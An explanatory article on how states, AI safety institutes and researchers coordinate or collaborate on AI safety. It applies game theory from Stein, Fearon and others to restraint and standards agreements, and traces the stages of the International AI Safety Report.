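# Coordination and collaboration between states on AI safety

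## What coordination and collaboration mean in AI safety

Coordination and collaboration are two forms of international cooperation on AI safety, the field of research and policy that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Parties coordinate when they agree on a goal and each work towards it alone, and collaborate when they do the work together. The parties may be governments, public institutes, companies or university researchers.

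*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) illustrates the distinction between coordination and collaboration with two cases from 2024. On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which reaffirmed their "shared intent" to guide AI so that it does good. The paper counts this as coordination because the ministers declared an intention without launching a joint effort to act on it. In December, the AI safety institutes of the United States and the United Kingdom, both government bodies, published the results of their pre-release tests of o1, a language model from the American company OpenAI. The paper counts this as collaboration because the institutes carried out a joint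 activity to reach a shared goal.

### The definitions

Bucknall and colleagues examined which parts of technical AI safety research rivals such as the United States and China could cooperate on at tolerable risk. They use "cooperation" to cover both coordination and collaboration. Coordination means that several parties acknowledge shared viewpoints, agree to pursue common goals "independently and in parallel", or both. Collaboration means "multiple parties jointly pursuing shared goals".

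They adopt these definitions for their own paper and say in a footnote that scholars agree little on what the three words refer to, and that work in international relations and reviews of usage in management science have come to different conclusions. The three words therefore have these senses from here on only as a working convention.

By definition, both coordination and collaboration require a shared goal, but only collaboration requires states to pursue it jointly. Suppose two governments both want to keep language models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. If they agree that developers need rules against this, and each then writes its own rules for the companies on its territory, they coordinate. If they put their experts in one team to design and run a test for the danger, they collaborate.

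The seriousness of an issue also does not determine whether states coordinate or collaborate on it. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each state can honour that agreement without working with the other, so it is an example of coordination, even though the stakes are far higher than in most joint research projects. It is therefore a mistake to treat collaboration as a later and more serious stage of coordination.

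Bucknall and colleagues use "and/or" in their definition of coordination, so parties that merely acknowledge a shared view qualify, even if none of them promises to do anything. In that case, their shared goal is only a shared opinion about what would be desirable. This broad definition usefully covers the many diplomatic texts that contain little else, but readers can infer very little from the word "coordination" alone about what the parties will do.

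Officials do not distinguish between coordination and collaboration. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU affirmed the importance of "international coordination and collaboration". A day later, ministers in Seoul wrote that they looked forward to "continuing our collaboration", and a UK government press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, presented their statement as a commitment to "work together". The index in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), however, separates signatures from joint work. It has one indicator for signing joint international statements, based on lists of signatories, and another for international joint evaluations, based on announcements from the network of AI safety institutes.

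*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the product of a meeting of scientists from several regions, argues that competitors can share a goal because certain safety advances give their owner hardly any competitive edge while everyone gains from their spread. It compares AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but collaborate on aviation safety information and standards. Bucknall and colleagues draw further reasons for states to cooperate from older technologies. A risk may cross borders so that no single state can manage it. States may want to reduce uncertainty about each other, as with the Open Skies Treaty, under which members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. A project may also cost more than one state can pay, as with the International Space Station.

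The form of cooperation depends partly on its goal, and the goals in AI safety include both restraint and pooling money or expertise. Each party can usually restrain itself, so parallel action is enough for restraint if the others believe it is happening. Parallel action defeats the purpose of pooling, since each party would still have to supply everything itself.

### The parties

Governments sign the statements and make the laws. A state can bind only the companies within its reach, so the ministers in Seoul recognised a role for each government in setting frameworks for AI risks in its own jurisdiction. Governments therefore do much of their work on AI safety separately, in parallel, however closely they consult.

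An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Its staff are engineers and scientists, so two institutes can share technical work that diplomats could only call for. Some institutes sit inside government departments and others are independent of government (*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, 2025). The American one belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, and the British one to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

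Several institutes and the international network that links them have changed their names. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its title. In June 2025, US Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick re-established the American one as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reported in December 2025 that it had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

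The institutes have continued to work together under their new names. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the British and American institutes tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026. But each institute also serves its own government. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed tracking strategic competition between the United States and China and protecting American AI from adversaries among CAISI's focus areas. The same staff may therefore work with one foreign government while monitoring another.

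Companies build most of the advanced models, so an institute that wants to examine one before its release needs the developer's consent or a law that compels access. OpenAI gave the two institutes access to o1 for a limited period, and they shared their findings with the company before the model's public release. Such access has since become more regular. In May 2026 CAISI signed testing and research agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) reported. UK AISI, the British institute, collaborates with Google DeepMind through a research partnership that provides for shared access to data and joint publications.

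Academics cooperate the least formally. According to Bucknall and colleagues, researchers in the United States and China collaborate more than those of any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook the United Kingdom as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers on AI safety. Most American papers on the subject still have no foreign co-author. The two governments had done far less together by the time they wrote. The two presidents first discussed AI at a meeting in 2023, and officials held a dedicated dialogue on it in Geneva in May 2024. A phrase such as "US–Chinese cooperation on AI" can therefore mislead, since two countries may collaborate through their universities while their governments barely coordinate.

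### Evaluation and verification

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes three techniques that the institutes used. In question answering, testers asked the model questions with known answers. Another model usually graded the replies, and a person then checked the grades. In agent tasks, testers gave the model a goal and software tools inside an isolated virtual environment. The model issued commands one at a time, and the testing software executed each one and returned the result, until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. In qualitative probing, a scientific expert reviewed the model at work to understand its abilities and limits in more detail.

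A model's score depends heavily on how testers set up and count its attempts. The American institute gave o1 ten attempts at each of 40 publicly available hacking challenges. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that o1 solved 45 per cent of the challenges if one success in ten attempts was enough, and 35 per cent on average across all attempts. The institutes also expected users to discover techniques that would improve on the measured performance, and warned readers not to take the results as a sign that o1 was safe or fit for release.

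A government can make little use of a foreign institute's figure unless it knows how the testers obtained it. The UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the institutes' network addressed this problem in its first guidance document, which covers the settings a model uses to generate answers and the criteria for scoring them.

Verification means checking whether a claim is true. Bucknall and colleagues use the word for technical procedures that could certify claims about an AI system or the resources behind it, such as the location and equipment of a data centre. Computer scientists often use it more narrowly, to mean establishing that software or hardware has a certain property, for instance by mathematical proof. Bucknall and colleagues include such proofs and also checks on whether a state complies with an international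 agreement.

Evaluation and verification are easy to confuse because both involve experts examining an AI system. An evaluator tries to find out something that is not yet known, whereas a verifier tries to confirm or refute a claim. In an example quoted by Bucknall and colleagues, finding out what data a developer used to train a model is evaluation, while establishing whether the developer trained it on a given dataset is verification.

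The o1 test shows why a party might need both. The institutes tested a version that lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public release, so their results apply only to that version. If OpenAI had told a third government that the public model differed from the tested one only in its added safeguards, that government could not have verified the claim from any score on a hacking challenge.

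### Two practical questions

Parties to either kind of arrangement need a way to know what the others are doing. Under coordination, each party works out of the others' sight. A government's signature on an agreement is public, but what its ministries do in the following year may not be, and its assurance that all is going well is only a claim. Under collaboration, the partners see at least the work they share, but that can be a small part of the whole. In the o1 exercise, US AISI and UK AISI worked together on the methods and on interpreting the findings, but each ran independent tests. Taking part in a joint project also doesn't show a partner what the other does outside it.

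Coordination and collaboration also differ in how much each party exposes. A government can write its own rules in parallel with others without opening its laboratories to anyone, but joint work tends to require more access. Bucknall and colleagues point out that partners in a joint test may need privileged access to each other's evaluation systems and to the model itself, and that techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities may also help a rival improve its own systems. The risk depends on the subject, since a joint test on cyber attacks may reveal a good deal of military interest, while one on biased text reveals little.

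The two questions are connected, because checking on a partner can reveal sensitive information about it. An inspector who enters a data centre to confirm how much computing power it has may also notice what hardware is installed, where it is vulnerable and which security systems protect it. Two governments that work entirely in parallel, partly to keep their secrets, would face this problem as soon as either asked the other for proof.

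## How game theory and management research use the same words

Scholars of international relations have used "collaboration" for agreements that a party can gain by breaking, and "coordination" for agreements where cheating hurts the cheater at once. Whether a government needs proof of what another is doing depends on this difference in incentives, which has little to do with whether the parties work side by side. Management researchers use the same words for stages of a project and for help between partners.

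### Stein's two dilemmas

The political scientist Arthur Stein's article on international regimes, *Coordination and collaboration* (1982), asked why self-interested states with no government above them would ever decide anything jointly. Most scholars start from Stephen Krasner's definition of a regime as the principles, norms, rules and procedures around which states' expectations converge in some area (reviewed in Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger's *Interests, Power, Knowledge*, 1996). Stein's concept is narrower. In the slightly revised version of the article in his book *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), a regime exists when a pattern in states' behaviour results from joint rather than independent decisions. An arms race is not a regime, even though each side's purchases depend on the other's. Membership of the United Nations is not one either, since it does not constrain what a member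 decides. By this test, a declaration on AI that leaves its signatories to act exactly as they would have anyway creates no regime, even if it counts as coordination for Bucknall and colleagues.

States often have no reason to give up independent decisions. When their interests coincide, each gets what it wants by acting alone. When one state already has its favourite outcome and the other is aggrieved, the satisfied state will not bargain it away. Stein identified two situations in which all the parties have a reason to give up independent decisions. In a dilemma of common interests, independent choices leave everyone worse off than another available outcome would. In a dilemma of common aversions, everyone wants to avoid a particular outcome but may end up with it, because the best choice for each depends on what the others do. Stein argued that states must collaborate to solve a dilemma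 of common interests and coordinate to solve a dilemma of common aversions.

These uses of "collaborate" and "coordinate" conflict with the definitions of Bucknall and colleagues. It is clearer to call a dilemma of common interests a "collaboration problem" and a dilemma of common aversions a "coordination problem", and to use "collaboration" alone for joint work and "coordination" alone for parallel work.

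### The restraint game

Suppose two states each choose between restraining their AI development and racing ahead. Each state ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as racing alone, both restraining, both racing, and restraining alone. The table lists State 1's payoff first, and higher numbers are better. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters for finding the equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither state can do better by switching alone.

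Illustration 1: the restraint game

| | State 2 restrains | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| State 1 races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If State 2 restrains, State 1 gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If State 2 races, State 1 gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained. This is the prisoners' dilemma, Stein's main example of a collaboration problem.

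These payoffs stay the same after both states promise restraint. Each state can still raise its own from 3 to 4 by racing in secret, which cuts its partner's to 1. If the partner finds out, it can start racing too, which raises its own payoff from 1 to 2 and cuts the cheater's from 4 to 2. The cheater's advantage lasts only until the other state notices and responds.

For this reason Stein held that such an agreement must define cheating and let each party detect it immediately. He cited the agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the International Coffee Agreement, under which exporters divided the market and monitored each other through an elaborate system. Such agreements are also more likely to acquire permanent institutions, because someone has to enforce them.

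### The standards game

Now suppose the two states each choose a standard for reporting safety test results. State 1 has built its tools around standard A and State 2 around standard B. Both lose most if they cannot compare their reports.

Illustration 2: the standards game

| | State 2 uses A | State 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 uses A | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| State 1 uses B | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Each state does best by using whichever standard, A or B, the other uses. There are two equilibria in which the states match, one where both use A and one where both use B.

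Without an agreement, the two states may fail to settle on the same standard. The game has a third equilibrium, in which each state chooses at random. State 1 picks A with probability 3/5 and State 2 picks it with probability 2/5. They then choose different standards 13 times in 25, and each gets an average payoff of 2.2. A state that accepts the standard it likes less gets 3, so even the loser of a negotiation over standards does better than it would if both states chose at random.

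Once the two have settled on A, State 2 may still wish they had chosen B. But if it switches alone, its payoff drops from 3 to 1. Hiding the switch wouldn't help, since State 2 benefits only if State 1 notices and follows. Stein therefore described a party that departs from such an agreement as publicly trying, at some loss to itself, to force the other into a different equilibrium. The parties need to know which standard to use, but they don't need inspectors to catch anyone secretly using another. Stein's examples of such agreements include the common railway gauge in Western Europe and the rule that flight control centres must have enough English-speakers on duty.

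The hard part is choosing the standard. Stein distinguished two kinds of rule for doing this, using the example of cars meeting at a crossroads. One kind depends on who the parties are, such as a rule that Cadillacs always go before Volkswagens, and the powerful will probably write it in their own favour. The other depends on the context, such as a rule that the car on the right goes first, so each driver sometimes wins. In the standards game, always picking A gives the states payoffs of 4 and 3, while alternating between A and B would give each an average of 3.5 if switching did not reduce the payoffs.

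### What "self-enforcing" means

Stein called agreements that solve a coordination problem self-enforcing, using the term more strictly than some economists do. The economist Lester Telser calls an arrangement self-enforcing if a party expects that cheating will leave it worse off in the end, because the others will retaliate. Stein required that the departure itself leave the party worse off immediately, however the others respond.

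A treaty on a common standard would be self-enforcing in Stein's sense, because a state that abandons the standard sees its payoff drop to 1 at once, even if its partner does nothing. A treaty on restraint would not be, because a state that breaks its promise sees its payoff rise to 4 at once and suffers only if its partner finds out and responds. Such a treaty could still be self-enforcing in Telser's sense if retaliation is likely and painful enough. That kind of self-enforcement depends on monitoring, so calling a treaty self-enforcing is not in itself a reason to do without monitoring.

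Two governments that pledge in parallel to limit AI development, and then each apply the limit at home, coordinate by the 2025 definition. But if each would gain by racing while the other held back, their pledge addresses what Stein calls a collaboration problem. A reader who applies Stein's claim that coordination is self-enforcing to this pledge will conclude that it needs no checks, even though Stein thought checks were indispensable in collaboration problems. With the payoffs above, a government that kept the pledge while the other broke it would get 1 instead of the 3 it expected.

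Bucknall and colleagues sort arrangements by who does the work, and Stein sorts them by what a party would gain from breaking them, so collaboration in the first sense can also be coordination in the second. If engineers from two countries form one team to write a common format for test results, they collaborate, but choosing the format is a coordination problem, and neither side has much reason to cheat on it afterwards. Joint work also doesn't remove the temptation to cheat where it exists. Partners in a shared research programme may each hold back their best people and hope to benefit from the other's results.

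### Chicken, and why preferences matter

A small change in the payoffs can turn one kind of problem into another. Suppose both states come to believe that a mutual race would end worse for them than restraining while the other raced. In the restraint game, mutual racing is then worth 1 to each state, and restraining alone is worth 2. The game is now chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face.

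Racing is no longer always the better choice. A state that is sure the other will race does best to restrain, which gets it 2 instead of 1. In both equilibria of this kind, one state races and the other restrains. If both restrain, each gets 3, its second-best outcome, but either could get 4 by racing alone.

Stein concluded that either coordination or collaboration, as he defined them, can solve chicken. The parties can coordinate on one of the two lopsided equilibria, for instance by agreeing on who gives way. Or they can collaborate by both accepting second best, in which case they need assurances against cheating, as in the prisoners' dilemma. He gave no-fault insurance as an example of collaboration. The philosopher David Lewis, whose work on conventions Stein drew on, would not have counted chicken as a coordination problem. Lewis's definition requires outcomes in which no party could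 make anyone better off by changing its own action alone, and in chicken the racing state could help the other by holding back. For AI, the game suggests that fear of a catastrophe makes a mutual race less attractive but does not protect mutual restraint from cheating.

If each state instead prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone, the lone racer's payoff falls below 3 and neither gains by cheating on a partner that shows restraint. But each is still unsure what the other wants. Stein called this an assurance game and gave extradition as an example, since some states require only assurance that others will reciprocate. Two governments in this position would need evidence of each other's intentions more than protection against the temptation to cheat. In lopsided cases, one party gains by racing whatever the other does, while the other would race only in response. An agreement between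 them would mostly restrict the party that is always tempted to race and assure the other that those restrictions hold.

Agreements on the same subject can address either a coordination problem or a collaboration problem, as Stein showed with radio frequencies. Countries had long taken whatever frequency was free, which avoided interference well enough. As the number of states grew and the airwaves filled, some poorer countries came to regard being shut out as worse than interference, and demanded planned allocation. For these countries, a coordination problem had become a collaboration problem, even though the technology was the same.

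A concern with relative advantage damages both kinds of agreement more than any other change in preferences. Stein assumed that each state wants to do well for itself. If each state instead cares only about the gap between itself and its rival, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both worth 0 in the restraint game, and racing alone is worth 3. Both states race without regret, so they have nothing to negotiate about. In the standards game, matching on A now gives State 1 an advantage of 1, matching on B gives State 2 an advantage of 1, and a mismatch leaves them level. State 1 therefore always uses A and State 2 always uses B, which leaves them with incompatible standards, although both would have done better in absolute terms by matching.

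This is an extreme case, since real rivals presumably care about both their own welfare and the gap, but it still casts some doubt on the restraint game as a model of an arms race. In the book, Stein challenged the usual view that arms races are prisoners' dilemmas. He thought that competition for advantage drives them, so his assessment of arms control was bleak, though he saw a role for it where one state is prepared to accept a somewhat inferior position.

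### Refinements by Snidal and Martin

Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, objected to treating the prisoners' dilemma as the one problem of international cooperation. He compared it with coordination problems as the number of strategies, rounds and players changed and as power became more or less equal. The two differed in how far states need institutions, how stable and adaptable their arrangements are, and what part a dominant state plays. Snidal offered the coordination model to supplement the prisoners' dilemma, not to replace it. His comparison across different numbers of players is useful for AI, because the number of states that matter varies widely between, say, a limit on the largest models and a common way of reporting test scores.

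Martin (1992), in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, argued that multilateral institutions, which bring many states under common rules, can be a feasible and efficient answer to coordination problems but not to collaboration problems. Powerful states choose among the workable forms according to their own interests, and the more they value the future, the more multilateral forms attract them. By this reasoning, a text with dozens of signatories suits a shared measurement standard better than a limit on AI development that each signatory would like to evade. The institutes' network has begun with guidance on measurement, which fits the theory but does not by itself confirm it.

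Martin also considered what she called suasion games, in which interests or power are so unequal that neither model fits well. She suggested that the United States may have been in one under the postwar monetary system, and she placed it in one within NATO, where it contributed a disproportionate share of the resources. A state with most of the leading AI companies and test facilities might likewise supply safety research that benefits others. Its difficulty would then be persuading them to contribute.

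### Fearon's objection

A more basic criticism is that states rarely face only one of the two problems. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, rejected the choice between coordination and collaboration that Stein's and Snidal's work had encouraged. He pointed out that there are almost always many ways to write a treaty and that states disagree about which is best. They must first bargain over the terms, much as in the standards game, and then enforce the agreement, much as in the restraint game. Fearon allowed that a very few agreements, such as guidelines for air traffic control, may be largely self-enforcing.

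A limit on AI development would almost certainly involve both steps. Before two states could address compliance, they would have to agree on what to limit, such as computing power, particular abilities or the release of models, and where to set the limit. Each would prefer the limit that harms its own companies least.

Fearon built a model with two phases. In the bargaining phase, two states hold out for different deals until one gives in. In the enforcement phase, they repeatedly play a prisoners' dilemma, and if either state catches the other cheating, both cheat from then on. The model includes a detection lag, which is how long a state can cheat before the other detects it and responds, and a discount rate, which measures how much less a state values later benefits than present ones. A long "shadow" of the future means a low discount rate.

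Applied to the restraint game, the model shows how quickly a state must be able to catch a cheat. Here the size of the payoffs matters as well as their order. Let them accrue every year, let r be the discount rate and let D be the detection lag in years. A state that keeps its word gets 3 a year. A cheat gets 4 a year until discovery and 2 a year from then on. Keeping faith is at least as good when

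3 ≥ 4(1 − e^(−rD)) + 2e^(−rD),

which simplifies to rD ≤ ln 2, or about 0.69. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, restraint survives if each side can discover and answer cheating within about 6.9 years. At 50 per cent, perhaps because leaders think that the next year or two will decide the race, the limit is about 1.4 years. If a lone racer got 5 instead of 4, even patient states with a rate of 10 per cent would need to respond within about four years.

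Stein was more doubtful that repetition could get states out of a prisoners' dilemma without a formal agreement. He argued that repetition works only if the game continues indefinitely, but states know they can disappear, and the stakes are usually so high that fear of exploitation makes them defect. His argument has some force for AI if a government believes that a lead of a few years could become permanent, because retaliating after discovering a defection would then be too late.

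Uneven terms make enforcement harder. Suppose that a version of the limit is worth 3.5 to State 1 and only 2.5 to State 2. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, State 2 will now comply only if State 1 can detect and respond to cheating within about 2.9 years. How the states settle the bargaining problem therefore affects how much monitoring they need afterwards. Using a single term for the whole agreement makes this connection easy to miss.

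Fearon found that a longer shadow of the future makes agreements easier to enforce but also makes states bargain harder, because the terms they settle on will bind them for longer. Earlier theorists had argued that it favours cooperation, since patient states fear retaliation more. Suppose that two deals would split a yearly benefit 60 to 40 in favour of one state or the other, and that each year without a deal costs each state a tenth of that benefit. If both deals are enforceable and neither state gives in at once, Fearon's formula gives an expected delay of 0.2/r years, which is two years at a discount rate of 10 per cent and four years at 5 per cent. In the restraint game, the same fall in the discount rate doubles the tolerable detection lag, from about 6.9 to 13.9 years.

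The exact delays should not be taken literally, because the model offers the states only two possible deals, and Fearon noted that real negotiators can usually divide the benefits in many more ways. The link between the bargaining and enforcement phases is more robust. If states expect that nobody could enforce a deal, they have no reason to bargain seriously, and one of them may concede the terms with no intention of keeping them. Quick agreement to an AI pledge with no means of checking compliance is therefore weak evidence that the signatories will change what they do.

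Fearon's objection counts against using Stein's terms to classify whole issues such as trade, arms or AI. It does not affect Stein's distinction between promises a party would like to break and promises it would not. A single agreement can contain both kinds, so each clause has to be assessed separately for what a party would gain by breaking it.

### Management research

Management researchers study relations between organisations, such as alliances and joint ventures, so their usage is relevant to AI institutes and companies. *Collaboration, coordination, and cooperation among organizations* (Castañer and Oliveira, 2020) reviewed how authors in nine leading management journals defined the three words between 1948 and 2017. Castañer and Oliveira said in an interview with Social Science Space (*Collaboration, Coordination and Cooperation Between Organizations*, 2020) that only 11 per cent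 of the articles that used any of the terms defined the ones they used.

The definitions that Castañer and Oliveira did find referred to attitudes, behaviour and outcomes, but these overlapped too much across the three words to tell the words apart. They therefore settled on two other differences. One is whether a goal is at the stage of deliberation or implementation, and the other is whether it belongs to all the partners or only one.

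From these they built new definitions. Coordination means jointly deciding on common goals, and cooperation means implementing them. Collaboration means voluntarily helping a partner with either the common goals or the partner's private ones. They found definitions from game theory too narrow for the range of relations between organisations. They also rejected an influential proposal to define collaboration as coordination plus cooperation, because that would make the word "collaboration" superfluous.

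Suppose two AI safety institutes plan a joint test of a new model. In this vocabulary, they coordinate when they agree on what the test should find out, and cooperate when they run it. If one of them then voluntarily lends the other an engineer for a purely national project, it collaborates.

The management definitions usefully separate a decision from its execution, which officials' statements often blur. When two governments announce that they have agreed on a goal, they are reporting coordination in this sense, and may not have implemented anything. But the definitions make "cooperation" a stage of the work, so the word can no longer cover every form of working towards a shared end. Partners who sincerely share a goal may also have a reason to cheat, since each may prefer the other to bear the burden, and the definitions do not capture this because they are concerned with goals and help.

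The table translates the three vocabularies and applies them to some typical activities.

| | Bucknall and colleagues | Stein | Castañer and Oliveira |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cooperation" | Coordination and collaboration together | No special definition; the general opposite of conflict | Implementing common goals |
| "Coordination" | Acknowledging shared views, or pursuing agreed goals in parallel | The remedy for a dilemma of common aversions; self-enforcing | Jointly deciding on common goals |
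| "Collaboration" | Pursuing shared goals jointly | The remedy for a dilemma of common interests; needs monitoring | Voluntarily helping a partner with common or private goals |
| Two states pledge to limit AI development, each at home | Coordination | A collaboration problem, if each would gain by racing alone | Coordination in agreeing the limit, cooperation in applying it |
| Two states each adopt the same format for test results | Coordination | A coordination problem, if both lose by a mismatch | Coordination in choosing the format, cooperation in using it |
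| Two institutes test a model together | Collaboration | Depends on what each could gain by departing from the plan | Coordination in setting the aims, cooperation in running the test |
| One institute freely lends staff to another's national project | Collaboration only if they jointly pursue a shared goal | No term for help as such | Collaboration |

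## How to tell which form an activity takes

Official texts often say too little about the work to show whether the parties do it jointly or in parallel. Four questions help to find out:

1. Do the parties have a common task beyond the agreement itself?
2. Do staff, data, money or access to systems cross from one party to another?
3. Is there one shared output?
4. Would the work stop if one party left?

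These questions are derived from the 2025 definitions. They are not an established scoring scheme, and Bucknall and colleagues do not use them. Counting the yes answers would be a mistake, because only a common task is part of the meaning of "jointly". Yes answers to the other questions are evidence of a common task, but each can mislead.

The common task must be something "beyond the agreement itself" because negotiating a text is already a joint activity with one output. If negotiation were enough, every signed declaration would count as collaboration, including the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which Bucknall and colleagues chose as their example of coordination.

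States can exchange information or money without working together. Two governments may send each other yearly reports on how they apply their own AI rules, while each still does its own work. One government may also pay for another's testing laboratory, in which case only the government that runs the laboratory does any work.

A single output is better evidence, since somebody has to fit the contributions together, but it doesn't settle every case. Suppose one institute tests whether a model can help with cyber attacks, another tests whether it can help with biological weapons, and they publish one assessment. Each worked alone most of the time, yet neither could have produced the whole assessment. The definitions have no rule for this division of labour. It seems reasonable to call it collaboration if the institutes planned the two tests as parts of one assessment, and coordination if they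 only combined two reports they would have written anyway.

The question about leaving is whether the others could carry on, not whether they would want to. Parallel restraint may collapse when one party leaves, as in the restraint game, even though each party could restrain itself alone. A joint project can also survive a departure. In the o1 exercise, either institute could have finished a smaller evaluation without the other. Work is therefore probably joint if it could not continue without one of the parties, but otherwise it may take either form.

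### Titles and verbs in official documents

On 1 April 2024, the British and American governments signed a memorandum titled *Collaboration on the safety of AI*. Their institutes planned to develop a shared approach to model evaluations, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, collaborate on technical research, share information and explore exchanging staff. In a statement to the UK Parliament, the British minister who signed the memorandum called these plans "joint activities".

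Only some of the activities in the memorandum have to be joint. The test was to be a common task, and the research would also be one if staff from both institutes worked on the same problems. The institutes could devise an approach to evaluations together and then apply it separately. Exploring exchanges does not oblige either institute to send staff, and two institutes can share information while otherwise working separately. At signing, the two governments had only agreed on what they intended to do. Under the 2025 definitions, the memorandum itself was coordination, and collaboration began when staff started the first common task.

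Some texts only announce collaboration. In June 2026, UK AISI published a joint statement by the United Kingdom and Germany "on collaborating" to ensure that developers build advanced AI safely. The statement is a declaration, like the one from Seoul, and whether the two countries collaborate depends on what their staff do afterwards.

"Coordination" is an equally broad term. In *Yoshua Bengio*, a February 2026 interview in Transformer, the computer scientist said that international coordination "can be informal" and that summits help it happen. Conversations at a summit might lead officials to acknowledge a shared view, which would count as coordination in the 2025 sense. They might also lead two institutes to plan a joint experiment, or have no effect.

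The classification therefore applies to each activity, meaning a piece of work with its own participants, task and product. One agreement can contain several activities, often in successive stages: the parties settle on a goal, somebody drafts the rules or methods, somebody carries them out, and somebody uses the results. Both the answers and the parties can change from one stage to the next.

### The International AI Safety Report

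The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio, reviews research on what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in October and November 2025. Bucknall and colleagues call the interim version a "collaborative effort" between 30 countries, the EU and the UN, but also cite it as evidence that diverse states "coordinate" on such initiatives. Both words can be right, because the work has several stages and parties other than the governments do most of it.

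The governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 gave the International AI Safety Report its mandate, and the British government then organized the work. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, it commissioned the 2026 edition, and its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) housed the secretariat, the office that runs the process. The institute had earlier presented the interim version as one of its own products. The other governments mainly nominated experts to an advisory panel.

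The rules for the first edition, in the UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), let the Chair make the final decisions on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. The panel was to meet at least twice for each report and comment on drafts, and the secretariat was to collect the comments and coordinate the edits. The Chair and the secretariat had to seek consensus among the panel's members. If they failed, the Chair decided, and no government could veto the wording. Members who still disagreed could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

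The 2026 edition kept this division between writers and governments. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), more than 30 people from universities, research institutes and other organisations in several countries wrote it, under the Chair, two lead writers and the leaders of individual chapters. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to the advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to representatives of companies and civil society. The writers had full discretion over the content and used the comments where they thought it appropriate. The panel, with nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies) and the UN, gave only technical feedback.

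Governments also have a role after publication. The UK Government's *International AI Safety Report* notice on the panel says that panel members will share and promote the findings in their own countries. For example, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) presented the November update to the Australian public and named the Australians who had contributed. The table classifies each stage.

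| Stage | Who acts | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the mandate | Governments at the Bletchley summit | Coordination between governments |
| Commissioning and administration | The British government, with some secretariat staff from Mila, a research institute in Quebec | One government's project, with some collaboration inside the secretariat |
| Writing | Independent experts in several countries | Collaboration between researchers |
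| Commenting on drafts | Nominees of governments and international organisations, among other reviewers | Limited collaboration between governments, if the nominees act for them |
| Promoting the findings at home | Panel members and their governments | Coordination between governments |

The commenting stage is the hardest to classify. The nominees share the task of improving one text, and they see drafts that the public does not. But they do not write the text, and it is not clear that they always represent their states. The July 2025 panel included a deputy general counsel at the US Department of Commerce and Canada's chief science adviser, but also a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an executive of the Japanese company Sony. The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. A Chinese nominee's place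 on the panel is therefore good evidence that China was willing to take part, but not that its government accepts any particular finding.

The American government's withdrawal shows why it matters whether the parties are governments or researchers. The United States has no nominee on the panel listed in the 2026 edition, and Bengio confirmed that the government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. Researchers at Harvard, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology nevertheless continued to work with colleagues abroad on the writing team, and the edition appeared on schedule before that month's summit in India.

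Descriptions of the Report tend to merge these roles. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the British minister Kanishka Narayan credits "strong collaboration across countries, organisations, civil society and industry partners". The press release carried by PR Newswire describes more than 100 experts as the authors, but Bengio and colleagues reach that number only by counting advisers and reviewers. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) is more precise about the interim version, which it describes as scientists working together, in contrast to state-led efforts that in its view cannot escape politics. It also warns that policymakers can co-opt or reframe independent expertise for their own ends, so collaboration between scientists does not guarantee that governments will use the results in the same way.

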